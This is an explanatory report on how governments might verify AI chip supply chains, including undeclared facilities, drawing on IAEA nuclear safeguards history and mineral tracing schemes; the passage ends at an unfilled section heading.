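# Verifying AI chip supply chains beyond declared facilities

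## How an AI chip is made and which sites get declared

AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nearly all advanced AI work depends on them and few firms can make them, so several researchers have proposed that governments could enforce rules on AI by keeping count of the chips. Confirming that count requires verifying the supply chain, which means checking what owners and governments report about the factories, warehouses and data centres that chips pass through, and whether they have left out any sites.

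Omitted sites are harder to catch. Suppose a country reports one chip factory, one packaging plant and four data centres to an inspectorate. Inspectors visit all six and find that the chips produced match the materials used and the serial numbers in the data centres match the list, so every site passes. Meanwhile, a second factory, listed in the local land registry as a maker of power electronics, makes the same chips and sends them to a warehouse the inspectors don't know about. The inspection reports are accurate, but the national total is too low because it leaves out the second factory's chips.

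The six reported sites are declared facilities, meaning that their owner or government has reported them to a verifier and opened them to inspection. The verifier is whoever does the checking, whether an international agency, a rival state, a regulator or an auditor. The second factory is an undeclared facility, an unreported site doing work that the rules cover. Nuclear inspectors, who faced this problem decades ago, distinguish between correctness (what a state declared is true) and completeness (it left nothing out). The six visits in the example tested correctness, but however thorough they were, they could not have tested completeness.

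### Who would want the checks

States that sign an agreement on AI have the most demanding use for supply-chain checks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask in effect how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping to a bilateral deal. They assume that any cheater would be a well-funded state. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow.

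Export-control authorities need to know where a chip or a machine went after a lawful sale. A company buying chips, or an auditor working for it, may only want the chain of custody for its own purchases, meaning a record of who held each item from origin to final use. That is a question about correctness, which a buyer can answer well without knowing about factories elsewhere.

No international body appears to inspect AI chip production today. Scher and Thiergart surveyed methods for verifying agreements that governments might one day make, and judged that most of the methods still needed years of research.

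### From sand to wafer

The body of a processor is made of silicon, which comes from silica, the main ingredient of sand. No verifier could monitor every source of silica. Furnaces turn it into metallurgical-grade silicon, which is about 98 per cent pure and mostly goes into steelmaking. To make the silicon pure enough for chips, refiners convert it into a gas, distil out the impurities and deposit it as a solid called polysilicon.

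Chips need polysilicon that is at least 99.999999999 per cent pure. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) names five main producers: Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the United States, Tokuyama and Sumco in Japan, and OCI in South Korea. Wacker and Hemlock together hold about three-quarters of the market. The association's filing, made for a US tariff investigation, puts forecast demand for chip-grade polysilicon in 2025 at 33,500 tonnes, or 2.4 per cent of all polysilicon. The rest goes into solar panels. US customs codes do not separate chip-grade from solar-grade polysilicon, so trade statistics cannot show how much chip-grade material crossed the border.

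The filing also claims that Chinese producers lack the equipment and know-how to make chip-grade polysilicon at scale, which a verifier should treat with some care. It puts China at 94.7 per cent of world polysilicon capacity, with 98 per cent of that for solar. In a market of some 1.4 million tonnes, the remaining 2 per cent would be more than 25,000 tonnes a year, compared with world demand for chip-grade polysilicon of 33,500 tonnes. Either much of this non-solar capacity falls short of chip grade in practice or the claim is too strong.

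Wafer makers melt the polysilicon and pull a single crystal from it. The largest crystals are about two metres long and weigh about 270 kilograms. The makers then saw the crystal into discs 300 mm across and polish them into the wafers on which factories build circuits. Six firms supply 92 per cent of the market, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the leaders are headquartered in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany. China is subsidising domestic firms to join them.

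Discussions of this stage often mention two minerals, though neither forms the body of an AI processor. One is high-purity quartz, which is used to make the crucibles that hold the molten silicon. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, counts two American producers, both around Spruce Pine in North Carolina, and lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia as other sources. The other mineral is gallium, which manufacturers use in lasers, power electronics and some specialised circuits. *Gallium* (Schnebele 2026), from the same survey, reports that China made 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, mostly as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium.

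### Printing the circuits

A chip factory, or fab, takes in blank wafers, light-sensitive resists, etching gases, acids and solvents. It builds the circuit in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a film, print a pattern on it with light, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that produce it. Fabs use most of the chemicals and many of the machines for every kind of chip.

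The fab's output is a wafer covered in identical rectangles, each carrying one circuit. Each rectangle is a die. The share of dies that work is the yield, and a rough calculation shows why a verifier has to know it. The processor die in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, measures 814 mm² in TechPowerUp's database. A common approximation for the number of whole dies of area *S* on a round wafer of diameter *d* is

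π*d*²/4*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, which gives 86.8 for a 300 mm wafer. The second subtracts about 23.4 for the incomplete dies around the rim, leaving 63 candidates. If 60 per cent of them work, a figure chosen only for illustration, the wafer yields about 38 good dies.

These numbers are approximate. *100x Defect Tolerance*, by Nvidia's competitor Cerebras, counts 72 full dies of this size on a wafer, which would give 43 good ones at the same yield. Yield varies more than the die count. *Methodology*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote for its data on chip components, gives a typical range of 50 to 85 per cent for advanced processes, with lower yields for bigger dies. At those yields, 63 candidate dies would give about 32 to 54 good ones.

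A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Cerebras cites a reported rate of about 0.001 defects per mm² for the process in question, or 0.8 per H100-sized die. If defects land at random, only about 44 per cent of dies that size would have none. Designers work around defects by switching off the faulty parts. Cerebras describes an H100-like die as having 144 fault-tolerant cores, and TechPowerUp lists 132 for the H100, so a die can have several dead cores and still be sold. Whether a die counts as working therefore depends partly on what the designer is willing to sell.

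One company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), does almost all of this fabrication. Epoch AI puts its share of the world's advanced logic capacity (logic circuits compute, while memory stores data) at around 90 per cent, with a plausible range of 85 to 95. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, which has about 70 per cent of the AI chip market, and for the large cloud and AI companies that now design their own, as Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes. Its lead looks smaller across all contract chipmaking, which includes chips for phones, cars and household goods. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5 per cent, Samsung's at 5.9 per cent and that of China's SMIC at 5.4 per cent.

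This could change, because Intel and Samsung both had chips made with their newest process generation, 2 nm, on the market in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) did not expect a 2 nm TSMC device until the third quarter. Current AI chips use older processes, so the list of fabs that matter is still short, but a verifier that based its list on one company would have to keep revising it.

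### Memory, packaging and servers

For AI work, a logic die needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and three companies make it for the leading AI chips: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out.

Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than a circuit board could. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 and from 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. When a package fails, its logic die and memory are scrapped too, although yields on the older version of CoWoS are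 95 to 99 per cent. AI chips use most of the world's HBM and CoWoS output but only about a tenth of its advanced logic wafers, so the fabs that make their logic dies also make chips for phones and computers.

Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged roughly eight weeks before. Months of production are therefore in testing, in transit or in storage at any moment, so a verifier who compared this month's wafers with this month's chips would be comparing different batches.

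After testing, the packages go to server assemblers, which are more numerous and scattered than the chipmakers. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* describes an Nvidia system inside a server from the American company Supermicro. The system has eight AI chip packages, each containing two dies. If those dies were the size of an H100's, the 38 good ones from the wafer above would make 19 packages, enough for two servers with three packages left over.

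Data centres come next, and are by far the most numerous of the advanced sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large ones worldwide and presumed that far fewer held cutting-edge AI chips. The estimates are now several years old, and their tenfold range suggests that verification may not be able to start from a complete list.

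### Which of these sites a state would report

Nobody has settled which sites states should declare. Baker sketches a hypothetical treaty to show that it could work, without recommending it. Each state would tell an international organisation the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of its cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips of data-centre quality could lawfully be only at production sites, data centres, storage sites or plants that destroy old chips, or in transit between these for a limited time. The presence of such a chip anywhere else would itself be a violation.

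Mines, polysilicon refineries and wafer plants are mostly absent from that scheme. Baker would have the verifier monitor certain suppliers' sales, which is much less intrusive than inspecting the suppliers. Baker also leaves open exactly which chips, equipment and data centres the rules should cover. This choice matters because a site counts as undeclared, and its omission as a violation, only if the rules cover it.

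### Four ways to obtain unreported chips

Baker then works through how a state might cheat on such a treaty. There are three ways to make chips in secret and one way to take them from the declared stock:

1. A declared fab under-reports its output. Its machines are all on the list, but it makes more chips than its owner admits to.
2. A declared fab contains undeclared machines, perhaps in a room that is missing from the floor plan shown to inspectors.
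3. The state builds an undeclared fab.
4. Somebody diverts finished chips, which means moving them from a reported use or place to an unreported one. Chips could go missing from a data centre or a warehouse, disappear in transit, or survive a destruction that took place only on paper.

An undeclared fab, like the second factory in the imaginary country, need not be big to matter. At 38 good dies a wafer, a plant finishing 1,000 wafers a month would make about 456,000 H100-sized dies a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 640,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025 on the 5 nm family of processes, which includes the one used for the H100. The hidden plant would account for about half of one per cent of that output. The state would still need HBM and advanced packaging, and would have to hide its purchases of them or make both itself.

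Baker argues that the list is exhaustive because a chip at an undeclared location was either made in secret or moved there from a declared one. If the state has truthfully reported every site with chipmaking machines, every machine at those sites and everything the machines produce, there is no secret production. If no chip has left its permitted locations, there has been no diversion.

The logic seems right for chips made after the rules take effect, but it is weaker for chips that already exist by then. A state could buy chips on the open market before signing and leave them off its first declaration. Inspectors could not find those chips missing from a declared site, because they would never have been at one. Buying ahead of a restriction is at least practical on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, the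 month American export controls closed off that trade.

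## What nuclear inspectors missed outside declared sites

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with incomplete first declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states without nuclear weapons are keeping their nuclear material in peaceful use. After North Korea agreed to full inspections, it reported how much plutonium it had processed. Baker recounts that the inspectors' routine work during the initial visits showed that the true figure was higher. In Iraq, at about the same time, the government had left whole plants out of its declarations, and the inspectors did not notice them until after a war.

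### Accounts, seals and visits

Treaties commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. The most important is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. A state that joins it without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which calls its checks "safeguards". These agreements all follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

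Under the template a state reports the facilities that hold nuclear material and keeps accounts of what is in them. The accounts split the material into areas, and each area has a material balance, a comparison of what came in with what went out or is still there. Any gap is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts + production) − (shipments + measured losses + closing stock)

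Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg, records 2 kg of losses and ends with 510 kg. On paper, 8 kg are missing. Measurement error could account for the whole gap if the plant's measurements are accurate to within 10 kg, but the gap would need another explanation if they are accurate to within 3 kg. The template therefore has the IAEA state the limits of accuracy along with each figure. At a plant handling ten times as much uranium, the same percentage error can hide ten times as many kilograms.

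Inspectors check the accounts by counting containers, weighing them, holding radiation detectors to them and sending samples to a laboratory. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch a thief who has emptied a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch one who has taken a little from each. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material. Inspectors also walk through the buildings to compare them with the floor plans the state submitted.

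Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. An inspector who finds a seal intact and nothing odd on the recordings can rely on the last count instead of repeating it. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The amount that concerns them is based on the "significant quantity", the IAEA's estimate of what one weapon takes: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for bombs.) Critics cited by Baker think these amounts are two to eight times too high, and that the intervals are out of date because modern plants enrich uranium faster.

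The system has a good record at declared sites. Baker found no known case, in about fifty years, of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under a safeguards agreement. This may show that inspections deter, but it also means that no state has seriously tested them. Iraq came close after invading Kuwait, when it planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards. It gave up because coalition bombing had happened to destroy other equipment the plan needed.

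### Why mines stay off the books

Uranium enters these accounts late. Under paragraph 33 of the IAEA template, safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing. Under paragraph 34, a state that exports early-stage uranium or thorium to a state without nuclear weapons must tell the agency the quantity, composition and destination, and an importing state must report the quantity and composition. Neither report is required if the material is for non-nuclear use. Full accounting and inspections begin only under paragraph 34(c), when the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that people in the field call this clause the starting point of safeguards.

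A state with its own uranium mines could exploit the gap. It could mill the ore into a powder called ore concentrate and truck it to an undeclared purification plant. The state would not have to file a trade report, because the powder never left the country, and inspectors would find no shortfall in the accounts, because the accounts do not cover ore concentrate. The secret plant would violate the state's agreement to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, but the accounts would contain no sign of it.

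The gap existed partly because the template tells the agency to concentrate on the stages from which a state could readily make weapons, and to do as little as possible elsewhere. Commercial interest probably played a part too, since the big uranium and thorium producers opposed safeguards on mines and mills, according to a negotiating history that Baker cites. The boundary has since moved upstream, and the Stimson Center describes the IAEA as considering another shift, through guidance known as Policy Paper 21, to include some of the processing of ore concentrate that comes before conversion (the chemical step that prepares uranium for enrichment).

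### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its declared facilities. The weapons programme ran in buildings next door.

Inspectors had little reason to look next door to a declared site, given their job. An IAEA paper for the agency's 1989 General Conference describes the goals of inspection as "mainly accountancy verification goals", meaning that inspectors should be able to confirm that a facility's records were correct.

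The agency had only weak ways to look beyond declared sites. It could ask Iraq for an explanation or request a special inspection elsewhere. By custom, though, it kept special inspections for cases where it already had credible evidence of a violation, which is hard to get without inspecting. It did not start using satellite images until the 1990s.

Experts have offered several explanations for why the template's negotiators left such a gap. The negotiators may have expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They may have thought that most states couldn't develop a complete fuel cycle on their own, that governments would never accept inspectors with broad access, or that inspectors had no good way of detecting hidden plants anyway. Baker points out that the experts give little evidence for these explanations. Iraq showed the danger of relying on intelligence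 agencies. The world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only because a US-led coalition defeated it in 1991.

The IAEA also missed secret facilities that Iran, Libya and Syria built under the same kind of agreement. In principle, its duty had always extended to material that a state failed to report, but it had no procedure for finding any. In March 1995, its Board of Governors reiterated that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare (IAEA 2013).

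### What the Additional Protocol added

To make that possible, the IAEA and its members negotiated a second template, the Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt on top of its comprehensive agreement. It expands what the state has to report to include uranium mines and mills, factories that make important equipment such as centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site, which covers the Iraqi case.

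Baker argues that such reports are useful even from a state that lies, because a detailed false report gives inspectors more claims to disprove. The reporting requirement also makes omissions riskier. If inspectors find a centrifuge workshop that a state was required to report but didn't, the omission is itself strong evidence, since there are few peaceful reasons to hide one.

The Protocol lets inspectors visit mines with 24 hours' notice, but it doesn't require the state to keep detailed records of the ore, and the agency must not check the state's reports on its mines "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors can therefore confirm that a mine exists and looks roughly as described, but they can't compare the amount of uranium mined with the amount that reached the declared plants.

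Environmental sampling is a more powerful tool. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of nuclear material. After Iraq, the agency decided that its existing agreements already allowed this, and the Protocol opened many more places to it. In Iran, inspectors sampled three sites that the government had not declared and found particles of processed uranium at all three. USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) dates the suspicious activity there to before 2003 and the investigation to at least 2019, so the particles seem to have survived for about fifteen years. By November 2024, Iran had still not explained two of the sites.

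The Protocol also allows a form of challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place the verifier suspects, declared or not. In principle this can be anywhere in the country, but at a location outside the reporting categories, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples. They may look around and use other instruments only if the samples leave the question open. A state that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, such as by giving access to a place nearby.

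Adopting the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and many states have not done so. Even for those that have, the IAEA can be slow to conclude that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force. Baker knows of no state that has built or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while its Protocol was in force, but considers the Protocol nearly untested because it dates only from the late 1990s and few states have tried to cheat since.

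### Who found the hidden sites

Wider access is of little use to inspectors who don't know where to go. Baker counted four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only prompt. In Iraq, the IAEA was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the war. The IAEA's routine procedures were not mainly responsible for leading it to the site in any of these cases.

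Some of the tips came late. The IAEA heard about Syria's reactor after Israel had bombed it, and took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Part of the evidence by then was that Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral. Syria said that hospitals needed it to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the building was destroyed. Iran disclosed one of its enrichment plants to the agency shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because it had learned that they knew about the plant.

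The count has limits, some of which Baker acknowledges. It covers four states, almost none of which had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, so it is weak evidence of what inspectors with the wider rights it grants would find on their own. It also leaves out any site that the intelligence agencies and the inspectors both missed. It treats North Korea as a case of intelligence tips, even though the IAEA's own inspections had shown that its plutonium declaration was false. A verifier can have good reason to suspect a hidden plant from the accounts at declared sites without learning where the plant is.

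I would still take the pattern seriously.

An international inspectorate has no spies of its own, and governments choose which tips to pass on and when. The inspectorate adds credibility, because other states may dismiss one government's accusation as propaganda but find it harder to dismiss what inspectors saw on site.

### Following ore and rotors in Iran

The 2015 Iran deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action), signed by Iran and six world powers, is probably the fullest attempt so far to monitor the early stages of a supply chain. Baker describes most of it as ordinary IAEA monitoring, done more often or at more kinds of site. The agency would continuously monitor uranium mines and mills, centrifuge production sites, and stores of spare centrifuges. Depending on the site, the methods included seals, cameras, counting and numbering items, and daily visits.

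The IAEA could track ore concentrate, which INFCIRC/153 leaves out of nuclear material accounting, and two centrifuge parts, rotors and bellows. A rotor is the tube that spins inside the centrifuge, and bellows are thin, flexible joints between sections of the tube. A centrifuge can't work without a rotor, so a record of every rotor limits how many centrifuges a state could have hidden.

Iran also had to notify the UN Security Council and get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports, which Baker considers the deal's one new mechanism. Iran would apply the Additional Protocol indefinitely, while the other verification measures would expire after 10 to 25 years.

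The design was strong because a secret enrichment plant needs both uranium and centrifuges. If, for illustration, inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of noticing missing ore concentrate and a separate 70 per cent chance of noticing missing rotors, Iran would have had a 30 per cent chance of hiding either one alone but only a 9 per cent chance of hiding both. This calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, but in practice they failed together because both relied on Iran's permission.

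### What the agency can no longer know

In February 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost access to the workshops that made, assembled and tested centrifuges. In June 2022, Iran removed the surveillance and monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

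Ordinary inspections also largely stopped after Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. A deal to bring them back, signed in Cairo that September, lasted until November. New attacks began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reported that the Bushehr power plant was the only declared site the agency had been able to inspect in the preceding period.

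The agency last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, as of the day the bombing began. It had verified all but 8 kg. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. A year later, the agency could not give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts.

The IAEA still could not locate the 440.9 kg or a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to a restricted report of 13 November described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency therefore could not rule out diversion. Its board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

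One enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is neither clearly declared nor clearly undeclared. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing started on the day of the planned visit. No inspector has ever been inside, and the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

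If inspectors return to Iran, they can compare the uranium they are shown with an old figure, allowing for what the bombing may have buried or destroyed, but they have no recent figure for centrifuges. If a workshop can make 100 rotors a month and nobody monitors it for a year, it could make up to 1,200 rotors that no inspector has counted. Counting the rotors Iran shows them would not tell inspectors how many are elsewhere. A year without monitoring at a chip factory would leave a similar gap in the count of chips.

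### How far chips resemble uranium

Baker concluded in 2023 that substantial preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI chips to a level that nuclear inspectors had already managed. That seems plausible for declared sites but more doubtful for undeclared ones, mainly because chips leave no radioactive trace.

Centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect from some distance. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Wiping a cloth along a data-centre wall won't show what the chips inside have been doing recently or what they were doing fifteen years ago. A chip factory leaves chemical residues, but many would be much the same if it made chips for cars. At unlisted locations, the Additional Protocol has inspectors take samples first and look more closely only if doubts remain. That rule would be nearly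 useless for chips, so inspectors would have to be able to go in and look.

Chip inspectors would face more innocent explanations than nuclear inspectors do. A hidden centrifuge plant is damning in itself, but a chip factory missing from the list may be making something that the rules don't cover. To find out, inspectors would have to examine the production line closely, which could expose the chipmaker's most valuable secrets.

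Based on the rough figures given earlier for wafer output, AI's share of it and good dies per wafer, fabs using the 5 nm family of processes would make about 2.4 million AI dies in three months. But an inspector can count and identify chips one by one, unlike uranium in a processing plant, which is often a powder, a gas or a solution, and some of which sticks to the pipes.

A chip verifier can also miss a few chips without failing. Baker's hypothetical treaty aims to detect "many" chips at undeclared locations, because the AI development that worries governments requires thousands. But nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for chips, and without one a verifier can't determine how often to inspect or how many items to check. Baker also notes that small tolerances add up. If a verifier might miss 5,000 chips from each of the four routes to obtaining unreported chips, a state that used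 all four could collect 20,000.

The passage of time helps verifiers more with chips than with nuclear material. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a hidden stock will outlast any treaty. Chips wear out, and newer models overtake them well before they do. A state might hide 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power, perhaps by buying chips before it signs. If the world total doubles every year, the hidden share falls to about 0.03 per cent after five years, even if every chip still works.

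How much an old stock of chips matters depends on what the rules are for. If each side mainly wants to stop the other from pulling ahead, the stock soon stops mattering. If the aim is to keep anyone from training a model above some fixed level of capability, the old chips are as useful as when they were new, and better algorithms may let them do more. Baker suggests that any threshold on computing power should ideally be adjusted as algorithms improve.

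The strongest reason to think chips would be easier to verify than nuclear material is that their production is concentrated. TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking, while uranium deposits, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are spread across many countries. A verifier with good access to a handful of companies would see most of the world's output of advanced chips. This helps less against a state that has decided to make its own chips. Iraq and Iran built secret plants outside the industry that inspectors were watching, and a state that can't buy from TSMC has a similar reason to build fabs at home.

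Events in Iran have also weakened one of Baker's reasons for optimism, that nearly all states had agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. Since then, two governments have bombed declared sites there. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable. Governments may now hesitate to hand over a list of their most important data centres.

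The nuclear analogy is weakest for raw materials. All material for nuclear weapons starts out as ore, so a complete record of ore concentrate would cap what a state could make from it, and the IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity. Tracking silicon would not provide a similar cap, because a secret plant would use so little. A blank 300 mm wafer weighs roughly 130 grams, so the plant imagined earlier, finishing 1,000 wafers a month, would use about 1.5 tonnes of wafers a year, or about 0.005 per cent of world demand for chip-grade polysilicon. Even if sawing and polishing wasted as much again, no one would notice it was missing. The rotor is a better parallel from the Iran deal, because it is a specialised part that a hidden plant can't do without. Its nearest equivalents in chipmaking are the machines inside the fab.

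## Tracing minerals from mine to refinery

A secret chip plant would use too little silicon for anyone to notice, and the same is probably true of most other minerals in a chip. But companies and governments have been tracing some of these minerals for about fifteen years, often in places where armed groups, traders and officials make money by evading the checks. That experience is useful to anyone designing chip inspections.

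### Six materials and their sources

Besides gallium and high-purity quartz, chipmakers depend on tantalum, tungsten, germanium and rare earths. Tantalum goes into capacitors, the small components that steady the current on a circuit board, and fabs use thin films of it to keep copper in the wiring from seeping into the silicon. Tungsten forms the vertical contacts between transistors and the wiring above them. Germanium goes into some transistors and, in larger amounts, into the glass of fibre-optic cables. Rare earths, a group of 17 similar metals, are used in polishing powders and in the magnets in motors.

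The US Geological Survey estimates output of these materials every year. The table uses its 2026 figures, with shares worked out from the tonnages.

| Material | World output, 2025 | Main sources | Does it have mines of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium (low-purity) | 900 tonnes | China 99% | No. Refineries recover it from bauxite and zinc ore |
| Germanium | No reliable total | China leads | No. It comes from zinc ores and lignite |
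| Tantalum | 2,500 tonnes | Congo 52%, Rwanda 16%, Nigeria 16% | Yes in central Africa, but Australian lithium mines produce it as a by-product |
| Tungsten | 85,000 tonnes | China 79%, Vietnam 4% | Usually |
| High-purity quartz | No total | United States leads | Spruce Pine's miners dig it out along with feldspar and mica |
| Rare earths (as oxide) | 390,000 tonnes | China 69%, United States 13%, Australia 7% | Some do. Others come out of heavy mineral sands |

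A by-product such as gallium is hard to trace because it has no mine of its own for an inspector to visit. Schnebele puts the average gallium content of bauxite at 50 parts per million. An alumina refinery processing 2 million tonnes of bauxite a year would therefore take in about 100 tonnes of gallium, a ninth of world output. Most of it would go to waste unless the refinery had equipment to recover it. An inspector would have to look inside the refinery to check, because even perfect bauxite records would not show whether it had this equipment. Chinese plants could also increase production without new construction, since they produce about 900 tonnes a year and have capacity for about 1,600.

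Output figures vary widely in quality. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) describes the available estimates of germanium output as difficult to verify because most producers publish nothing. Goodin rounds American quartz sales to the nearest 100,000 tonnes to protect the two producers' confidential data. The reported fall from 200,000 tonnes in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025 could therefore reflect an actual fall of anywhere from almost zero to almost 200,000 tonnes. Trade statistics don't help either, because customs codes group high-purity quartz with ordinary sand and quartz.

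*Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) estimates mine output in Burma, Thailand, Madagascar, Malaysia and Vietnam from China's reported imports, which would miss ore that crossed the border unrecorded. The first edition of the USGS summaries had a footnote describing China's own 2024 figure as a production quota that excluded undocumented mining. The USGS removed the footnote a month later, according to its *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026), and the corrected table doesn't make clear whether the total includes such mining.

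Refining often happens far from the mines. Friedline (2026), in *Tantalum*, lists China, Germany and Kazakhstan as the main suppliers of tantalum metal and powder to the United States, though none of them mines much of it. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), a year-long investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, found that eight smelters processed most of Rwanda's coltan, the ore of tantalum. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. Malaysia, Estonia and Japan sell the United States rare-earth compounds made from other countries' ore.

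### Good origin and full accounting

People use "tracing" for two different aims. One is to assure a buyer, such as a phone maker, that the ore for its tantalum came from an acceptable mine. The buyer can trace its own purchases back and refuse any sack of ore whose seller can't show where it came from, but it doesn't need to track where the refused sack goes.

A verifier looking for secret production would care most about the ore that a tracing scheme rejects. Suppose a mining district digs 100 tonnes of ore a year, and a scheme honestly traces 60 tonnes of it to a reputable refinery. That gives the phone maker all the proof it needs, but the verifier still doesn't know where the other 40 tonnes went. To find out, the verifier would have to draw up a material balance for the whole district, as nuclear inspectors do for a single plant.

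That balance would have to cover every mine, trader and buyer. It would also have to show that each shipment went to a known user, because an ordinary sale could otherwise supply a hidden plant. Today's mineral schemes mostly serve the phone maker's purpose, so they check whether declarations are correct but do little to show whether they are complete.

### Tags, ledgers and smelter audits

At the mine, an official weighs a sack of ore, attaches a uniquely numbered tag and records the mine, date and weight. Traders and exporters add their own records, so in principle anyone holding the sack can trace it back to the mine. ITSCI (2026) has run such a scheme for tin, tantalum and tungsten ores in central Africa for about fifteen years. It hands out tags every two weeks, basing the number on what each mine could plausibly produce.

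Tags are attached to sacks rather than to the ore itself, so anyone with a spare tag can make ore from any source appear to come from an approved mine. The plausibility estimate is meant to prevent spare tags, but it only works if it's accurate. If a mine yields 2 tonnes a month and the estimate is 5, the spare tags can cover 3 tonnes of ore from elsewhere each month.

A digital ledger keeps the same records on several computers, so nobody can alter an entry later without being noticed. It doesn't prevent an official from entering the wrong mine at the start. One advantage of a shared ledger is that it could add up what different exporters claim to have bought from one mine, but only if they all use it. In Rwanda, at least two schemes compete for exporters, and Global Witness reports that some companies have begun using their own.

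Further down the chain, auditors go to the smelters because there are few of them and because nobody can trace the metal back once a smelter has treated ore from many places with heat and acid. The main programme is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, run by an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative. Its auditors examine how a smelter checks its suppliers, including whether the mines could have produced what the smelter bought.

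Auditors usually see only one smelter's purchases. If a mine that can produce 10 tonnes a month is recorded as selling 8 tonnes to each of three smelters in one month, each auditor sees a plausible 8 tonnes, although the total is 24. Global Witness argues that the audits therefore can't rule out smuggled ore. The Responsible Minerals Initiative called that conclusion unfounded and pointed to the long delays between mining and delivery, which in at least one case exceeded a year. Delays may explain why a particular shipment is missing from a particular audit, but they don't let the auditor see what the other two smelters bought.

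### What a national balance shows

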